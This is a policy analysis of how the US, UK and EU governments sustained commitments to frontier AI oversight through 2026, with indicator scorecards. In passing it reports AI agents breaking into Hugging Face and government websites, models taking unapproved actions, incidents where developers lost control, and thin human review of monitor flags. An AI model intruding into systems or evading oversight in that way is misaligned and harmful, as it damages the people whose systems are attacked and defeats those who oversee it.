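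Later that month, Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

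A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with de Zoete's statement that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. American testers may have finished with Astra early enough for the British to test it before release, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

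The British government announced on 12 October, about six weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1, that access had resumed. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, as saying that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If the companies complied with the White House's request, the institute also lost its chance to examine Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models before the public could use them.

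Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, according to a Telegraph report cited in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He said a recent summit with King Charles had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. The arrangement still depends on goodwill in Washington, as Narayan acknowledged when he said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

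### The British debate over legal powers

Parliament had been getting impatient for some time. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face break-in and asked whether the government still thought developers' voluntary commitments were sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later Byrne, who chairs the business committee, complained to UK AISI that it had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", he wrote (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). If a committee chair can't get a prompt meeting, the institute will have trouble getting its findings to the people who could turn them into law.

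Parliament's human rights committee went further that month, calling for an AI bill and a single oversight body with power to impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee pointed out that regulators could not test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. Its criticism was unsurprising, since its chair, Alex Sobel, also introduced the bill to ban superintelligence.

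The government set out its own plans on 12 October, the day it confirmed the return of access. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), says that two pilots using frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems. It also says that ministers will extend this work and prepare for serious incidents involving AI agents.

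The plans for developers were much vaguer. Ministers would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to protect services such as hospitals against AI systems that evade human oversight. They would also look at how organizations could report serious incidents and near misses. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", which leaves the government to decide what is necessary.

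Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research body, saw "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the announcement. She added that a duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims, the operators of essential services, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Infosecurity Magazine was more positive, reporting that the bill would be amended. The government's text supports Polo, because exploring an amendment commits ministers to very little. Her criticism applies less to the security work on government systems, which had already led to repairs.

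The most detailed proposal came on 18 November from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in its report *Guardrails for Growth* (HC 689). Developers had assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that each company set its own safety threshold and judged for itself whether it had met it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee listed ten gaps in British law and practice:

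- no definitions of unacceptable harm or of risk thresholds
- no statutory power to access models
- no independent verification of developers' safety claims
- too little control over training, testing, internal use and containment
- no mandatory, independently checked safety assessment before a high-risk system is deployed
- no mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses
- no power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment
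- too few safeguards for models whose release is irreversible
- inadequate liability and routes to compensation
- too little protection for whistleblowers

To close them, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from UK AISI. The regulator could pause high-risk training, delay or block a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, and UK AISI would supply the technical evidence.

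Keeping the institute separate from the regulator matters because developers may be less open with testers who can ban their products. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion piece from the previous December, proposed making the institute itself the regulator. That would use its expertise directly, but engineers who now show its testers a half-finished safeguard might consult lawyers first. The committee's design would keep some of that openness, but not all of it, because developers would know that the institute's evidence could reach the regulator.

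Burnham set out the government's position most clearly when he appeared before MPs twelve days later. He wanted international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. At home, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Companies can decline that offer, so the institute's access is still voluntary for now, as is the testing that Labour's manifesto promised to make compulsory.

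### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has several of the powers that the British committee wants. The AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office does most of the Commission's work on these duties.

The Commission usually starts by requesting documents or other information. It must tell the developer why it wants the information and when the answer is due, and it can fine the developer for a false or misleading answer. Before sending a formal request, the AI Office can start a structured dialogue with the developer, which is closer to the British way of working.

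If a developer's answers don't settle whether it is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The developer then has to provide access, which can include the source code. Depending on the results, the Commission can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

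Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion for refusing access, whereas refusing UK AISI carries no legal penalty.

These powers are not evidence of influence until the Commission uses them, and some uses are stronger evidence than others. A request for information shows that officials are paying attention, but the developer may answer it and carry on as before, so on its own it should score 0. A Commission decision that relies on the answer should score 1, and a repaired safeguard or a delayed release should score 2. Early uses may be hard to see from outside because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets. The powers were also only four months old in early December 2026, so it was too early to expect a contested recall.

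### Would compulsion have found more?

De Zoete argued for consent in his September letter to the Commons committee. He wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models that represent jumps in capability across the industry, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. One could add that a developer that cooperates willingly may explain how its safeguards work, switch some of them off for a test and help testers understand a strange result, while one under legal orders may hand over only what the law requires.

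The vulnerabilities reported in the system cards support his view. So does the early access to GPT-6 Astra, because the Commission's powers under European law mainly concern models on the EU market and don't guarantee it access before release. Companies have sometimes given British testers earlier access than that law would.

But nobody knows what the same testers would have found if they had also had legal powers, and developers choose which models to submit. Relying on developers' consent also failed with Mythos 5.1, a successor to the models whose skill at cyberattacks had alarmed governments. An institute concerned with security would most want to see this sort of model.

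A British access law might not have helped in that case. Anthropic was offering the model only to American organizations, so a law that applied to products on sale in Britain probably wouldn't have covered it. Even a broader law could have left Anthropic with conflicting orders from Britain and the United States, which had already used its powers to cut off foreign access in June. A legal right to access works best when a company wants to sell in the country and its own government allows it to cooperate.

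Voluntary cooperation and legal powers are also easier to combine than de Zoete's argument suggests. Bank supervisors can demand a bank's records, yet they still learn a good deal from informal conversations, partly because bankers know the supervisors could demand the records instead. British testers have made useful findings by working with developers voluntarily, so a new law should protect those relationships. The law would be most useful when a developer that sells in Britain decides to stop cooperating with the institute.

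## Would the indicators have predicted 2025 and 2026?

The scorecard follows one commitment per government. For the United States and the United Kingdom, it is each country's safety institute. For the European Union, it is the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which the AI Office helps to enforce. Each score below uses only what a coder could have known on 31 December of the year being scored.

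### Scores at three checkpoints

The rules turned out to have two gaps. First, they have no survival score for commitments that haven't started, so those get 0 here (a law counts as started once it is in force). Second, the AI Act as a whole isn't mainly about frontier AI, so someone applying the rules literally would leave it out of the first row. The scores below treat its chapter on general-purpose models as a separate bill.

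**United States: the safety institute**

| Indicator | December 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings and bills | **1:** Senate hearings on advanced models, but no bill passed a chamber | **1:** The institute's bill cleared a Senate committee but not the Senate | **1:** New bills on testing advanced models, but none passed a chamber |
| Legal basis | **1:** Decision by the Commerce Department | **1:** Same | **1:** Same |
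| Money and staff | **0:** No appropriation or director yet | **1:** First $10 million appropriation | **1:** $10 million again, worth less after inflation |
| Survival | **0:** Announced but not yet working | **1:** Working, under the president who founded it | **1, kept:** Eleven months into Trump's term |
| Influence | **0:** No findings yet | **0:** Published joint tests, but no known effect on a decision | **2:** OpenAI fixed two flaws that it found |

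**United Kingdom: the safety institute**

| Indicator | December 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings and bills | **1:** A Lords committee took evidence on large language models | **1:** Committee reports, but no frontier bill passed a chamber | **1:** Discussion within wider AI inquiries, so arguably 0 |
| Legal basis | **1:** Ministerial decision | **1:** Same | **1:** Same |
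| Money and staff | **1:** Start-up money and first staff | **1:** Second year of funding, but no published figures to rule out a cut | **1:** Same problem |
| Survival | **1:** Working, under the government that founded it | **1:** Nearly six months into Labour's term | **2, kept:** Nearly eighteen months into Labour's term |
| Influence | **0:** No known effect on a decision | **0:** Companies mentioned its tests, but reported no change | **2:** Anthropic restructured part of its safeguards |

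**European Union: the rules on general-purpose models**

| Indicator | December 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings and bills | **2:** Parliament adopted its version in June | **2:** Parliament approved the Act in March | **1:** Only proposed amendments |
| Legal basis | **0:** A political agreement, not yet a law | **2:** Law in force, though the duties had not begun | **2:** Duties in effect since August |
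| Money and staff | **0:** No AI Office yet | **1:** The office's first year | **1:** Second year, but no separate budget figures to rule out a cut |
| Survival | **0:** Not yet in force | **1:** One month into a new Commission | **2, kept:** Thirteen months into the new Commission |
| Influence | **0:** No duties to act on | **1:** Developers helped to draft a code for complying with the Act | **1:** Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused |

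Several of these scores are debatable. A lenient coder might give both institutes 1 for influence in December 2024, because companies mentioned the institutes' tests when releasing models. Someone who counted all AI bills would give Britain 2 in the first row that year, because the House of Lords had passed a private member's bill to create an AI regulator. That bill covered AI in general and lapsed when the election was called.

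### Hits and misses

None of the three commitments had ended a year after any checkpoint, counting early December 2026 as a year after the last one, although the EU's duties on general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. Predicting survival was therefore easy. One way to grade such predictions is the Brier score, which measures how far the stated probabilities were from what happened:

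Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave each commitment a 90 percent chance of lasting another year would have scored 0.01. The scorecard's totals aren't meant to be probabilities, but a forecaster who read 4 out of 10 as a 40 percent chance would have scored 0.31, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50 percent every time.

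So if ordinary inertia is already a good predictor of whether an office will close, the scorecard doesn't help with that. It might still help predict how a surviving commitment will change, though some rows did this much better than others.

*Hearings and bills* predicted little. The American score was 1 at every checkpoint, while the institute changed considerably. Raw counts would have done worse, because the rise in AI bills in Congress in 2023 and 2024 would have suggested that a federal frontier law was coming, and there still wasn't one in early December 2026. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues listed three bills from the previous Congress that dealt with advanced AI or the institute, none of which had become law.

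The row also leaves out state legislatures, which produced the American laws that did pass. In 2024, California's legislature approved SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California opposed it in an open letter, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of the catastrophic harms it aimed to prevent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and also called for rules based on evidence. A coder would still have given California a 2 in December 2024, because the bill had passed a chamber. That score would have been the row's best prediction, since Newsom signed SB 53 nine months later.

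The EU's score for hearings and bills dropped in 2025, just as the duties on general-purpose models took effect. Legislators tend to move on once they have passed a law, so a falling score in this row may mean the commitment is maturing.

*Legal basis* clearly predicted the outcome in the European Union. The EU's score of 2 in December 2024 suggested that the rules would last, and the duties began on schedule in August 2025. The Omnibus of 2026 delayed other parts of the Act but left these duties unchanged. The indicator was most clearly wrong about CAISI, the American institute, which survived without a statute. In December 2024, the institute and Biden's reporting duty for large models both scored 1, since a president acting alone could end either. Three weeks later Trump ended the duty but kept the institute.

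*Money and staff* explains that difference better, because only the institute had an appropriation and staff. But the indicator was badly wrong in December 2023, when the American institute and the EU's rules both scored 0 because they were new. Both had money and staff within a year, so a low score for a commitment only weeks old should count for very little.

The *survival* indicator worked for Britain, whose institute scored 2 in December 2025 and then survived another change of prime minister and the closure of its parent department. The American institute scored 1 only because Trump was three weeks short of a full year in office. Both institutes were marked *kept* for direction. For the American institute, that mark was correct at the time but misleading about 2026, when the White House took much closer control of it.

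The *influence* indicator made the worst prediction. CAISI had full marks in December 2025, and a strict coder would give it 0 a year later. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent showed that an AI company would act on CAISI's findings, but gave no evidence that the White House would act on them or let CAISI publish them. Britain's score fell less, from 2 to 1. The European Commission's enforcement powers are too new to judge.

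In December 2024, the American and British institutes scored the same on all five indicators. A year later they differed only in survival, and only because of those three weeks. Yet by late 2026 the British prime minister was reading his institute's warnings to MPs, while officials from the American institute were reporting informally to the White House and had stopped publishing assessments. The important difference was in the politicians above them, and none of the indicators measures that.

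### How much the weights matter

The scores are more useful separately, but people will be tempted to add them up, so this table shows the total for the United States as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | December 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five rows count equally | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Legal basis counts three times | 29% | 43% | 57% |
| Influence left out | 25% | 50% | 50% |

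With equal weights, American commitment seems to grow by the same amount each year. Without the influence score, the growth stops in December 2024, so all of the apparent improvement during 2025 comes from OpenAI's repair of two software flaws. Scoring on 20 January 2026 instead of 31 December 2025 would have raised the last figure in the first row to 70 percent, because the survival score would have risen from 1 to 2.

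Comparisons between governments change less when the weights change. With equal weights, the UK and the EU tie at 70 percent in December 2025. If legal basis counts three times, the EU gets 79 percent and the UK 64. Without influence, the EU gets 75 percent and the UK 63. The United States comes last each time, so its position depends less on the weights than its trend does. The scores measure commitment rather than results, so the order doesn't show that Europe was safer.

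### Why attention returned in 2026

Attention to frontier AI rose again in 2026 as the risks became easier to see. In the spring, new models from Anthropic and OpenAI alarmed officials with their skill at cyberattacks. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Other agents tried to hack government websites. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the first real-world incidents in which developers temporarily lost control of AI systems. It says the incidents involved all the leading companies and began with systems the companies were running internally.

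Their report describes a trend that could keep the subject in the news. Companies are giving AI agents more of the work of building AI, including checking other agents. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which studies loss-of-control risks, so their alarm is unsurprising, but the figures come from the companies themselves.

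By November, AI was also an election issue. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

These results are weaker evidence about frontier AI than they look. The poll put AI and data centres in one question, so a voter worried about electricity bills and a voter worried about superintelligence would have given the same answer. The ballot measures were about data centres. The Senate also voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill about data centres, which would protect households from the cost of supplying the centres with power. The poll also didn't have voters rank AI against the economy or health care. According to Leicht, AI safety had disappeared from view on that kind of question.

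Still, some of the winners campaigned on the risks of advanced AI or have plans for it. William Lawrence, a new Democratic representative from Michigan, called for a pause in AI development and opposed a local data centre. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's new Democratic senator, wants to ban superintelligence and create an independent safety agency. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and SB 1047 as a state senator, is also moving to Congress.

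The 2023 surge depended heavily on a few leaders, whereas this one has support from voters, even if many of them were thinking about data centres. It may lead to more lasting changes in government, because reorganization in Peters and Hogwood's data rarely peaked before public concern did.

### Did the second wave build on the first?

Government attention may have returned because the commitments of 2023 lasted and gave governments something to build on. Or new models and break-ins may have created a second wave, which would have come even if every office from 2023 had closed. The new measures of 2026 should rely on the staff, agreements and legal texts that already existed if the first explanation is right, and mostly bypass them if the second is.

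The main American measure was Trump's June order on voluntary testing, and law firms disagree about where it came from. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the order's assessments may build on CAISI's existing tests, which began under Biden. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* connects the order to Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* calls the June order the first to give the federal government a role in proactively assessing what advanced AI can do. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) similarly calls it the administration's "first direct engagement" with testing frontier models before release.

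The last two descriptions may be right about Trump's own orders, but they leave out CAISI, which was testing models for this administration before June. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* also wrongly dates the centre's work with OpenAI and Anthropic to early in Trump's term. The institute had signed agreements with both companies in August 2024. Such mistakes make the second wave look newer than it was.

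The text of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nonetheless supports the second reading. It never mentions CAISI. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work on testing. They consult the Commerce Department, among others, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The NSA's director decides which models the arrangement covers after consulting a list of officials that doesn't name anyone from Commerce.

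The method is also new. Biden's order used a public threshold based on computing power, and its reports covered the results of safety tests in general. Trump's order uses a classified benchmark of a model's cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking wouldn't meet the order's definition. The order provides no money, so carrying it out depends on what Congress appropriates.

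Commerce was almost left out of the consultation. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May after inviting top AI executives to the signing. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), that draft omitted the Commerce Secretary and gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. The White House evidently came to think Commerce worth including, but an administration building on CAISI's work would probably have included it from the start.

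That month, Trump reportedly rescinded another instrument from Biden's term, the national security memorandum of October 2024, through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Biden's memorandum had made the institute the government's main contact with companies for voluntary tests. The new memorandum reuses one older text by requiring the Secretary of War to update the department's directive on autonomous weapons and review it every year. But that directive dates from 2012, so it isn't a legacy of the 2023 surge.

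People and working relationships lasted better than legal texts. CNA reported in October that the centre had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, even though the order doesn't name it. The plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House also suggests someone there wanted their expertise. The consortium that NIST founded in 2024 gained six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security. FedScoop traces that reorganization to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, so the break-ins of 2026 can't have caused it.

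Seven proposals for the next Congress are divided over which part of government should handle frontier AI. Three would use the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers, Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST, which is part of the department, lead the testing of models, and Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST set standards for AI agents. Of the other four, Gottheimer's bill on testing models before release relies on the NSA, and Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns. El-Sayed and the sponsors of the superintelligence ban both want a new agency.

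Some outside researchers assume that the centre will continue to exist. Pistillo and colleagues want it to set up a task force to write a standard for what companies must disclose about handing research over to AI agents, which they would be unlikely to propose if they expected the centre to close.

The first reading fits Europe much better. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 because a law passed in 2024 had set that date, and they would have begun even if there had been no break-ins. In Britain, the institute tested the new models and found some of them taking unapproved actions. Much of what Andy Burnham told MPs came from its letter, and the business committee's proposed law would keep the institute as the source of technical evidence. The institute, set up in 2023, helped to produce the second wave of attention as well as the response to it.

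The new models and the intrusions would have drawn attention whatever governments had done in 2023, so the second reading is probably right about why attention returned. The first reading is right about much of the British and European response. In Washington, the older work supplied expertise and contacts with companies, but most of the authority passed to security agencies that existed long before ChatGPT. If CAISI had closed in 2025, the June order could have looked much the same, although the NSA might have needed longer to start testing.

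### Scoring the accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control. Companies would monitor their models in training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that get into systems without permission. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and an independent auditor from outside the company would check it too. An independent committee of the board would review the results and make sure the company fixed any problems.

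None of the four layers is a government office. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In November, ABC News reported that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The Tribune's *Trump forms Super Intelligence Force to cement US dominance in next-gen AI* names the force's leaders as Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The force coordinates federal policy and is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

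The table scores both as of early December 2026, with CAISI for comparison.

| Indicator | Accord | Super Intelligence Force | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings and bills (Congress as a whole) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Legal basis | **0:** Voluntary agreement | **1:** Presidential decision | **1:** Departmental decision |
| Money and staff | **0:** None from the government | **0:** None reported, and its leaders have other jobs | **1:** $10 million, but falling in real terms |
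| Survival | **1:** Two months old | **1:** Two months old | **2, altered:** Nearly two years into Trump's term |
| Influence | **1:** Companies have set dates for carrying it out | **0:** No findings yet | **0:** No traceable decision, on a strict reading |

The accord scores 1 for influence because of a meeting on 3 December, where the force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Crediting the force with the same meeting would count one event twice. The accord will deserve a 2 if a company hires an auditor because of it and changes a release after the audit.

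On paper, the accord looks like shallow attention. To sign it, companies had to do little more than attend a lunch at the White House, and one that drops out faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. The force's main product will be a report, which makes it the sort of body that Lowande and Poznansky consider easy to undo. But the accord and the force are both very new, and the zeros of December 2023 suggest that two months is too early to write off a commitment.

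The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies has a firmer basis. Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony from executives and the production of documents. The agency can do this under consumer protection law that is much older than AI, so the investigation could continue if Trump lost interest in the accord or disbanded the force. The investigation also did not originate in the offices of 2023.

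### Dates that will test the scorecard

The tests so far are weak. The nine sets of scores, from three governments at three dates, follow only three commitments. The United States and Britain each had one change of party, and the new European Commission kept its old president. The results also depend on which commitments were chosen, since the record would include a failure if the American scores had followed Biden's reporting duty instead of the institute.

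The scores use only what was known at each date, but hindsight is harder to remove from the choice of indicators. They were chosen in late 2026, when it was already clear that funded offices had outlasted an executive order. Because those events helped shape the scorecard, its fit with them is only weak evidence that it can predict, whereas predictions about 2027 would test it without hindsight.

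Based on the December 2026 scores, the EU's rules on general-purpose models should remain in force, and CAISI should stay open with roughly the same funding. The accord is the most likely to fade. New York's RAISE Act should start on time, since it is already law and its start date is weeks away. We will know in the next few months whether the American predictions hold.

| Date | What is due | What would suggest lasting commitment |
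|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2026 | Stopgap funding for US agencies expires | Congress gives CAISI more than $10 million, in a full-year bill or as an exception in another stopgap |
| 31 December 2026 | Accord companies form internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for controls | The companies name the auditors and give them access to unreleased models |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Developers publish safety plans, and Congress doesn't override the law |
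| Early January 2027 | The new Congress begins, and unfinished bills have lapsed | Members of both parties quickly bring back the FRONTIER Act or the bill to put CAISI into law |
| 31 January 2027 | Accord companies have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting | Outsiders can read the standards and see what the committees did |
| About 1 February 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force reports | The report leads to a budget request or a bill |

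The Senate's bill on the institute took nearly fourteen months to return after it last lapsed, which is a useful benchmark for the January test. A new version within a few weeks would suggest that the issue had become a higher priority for its sponsors. Congress might also give AI a committee of its own. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel, though by November some future committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against one. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI but lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said whether he supports one, according to Lau and colleagues.
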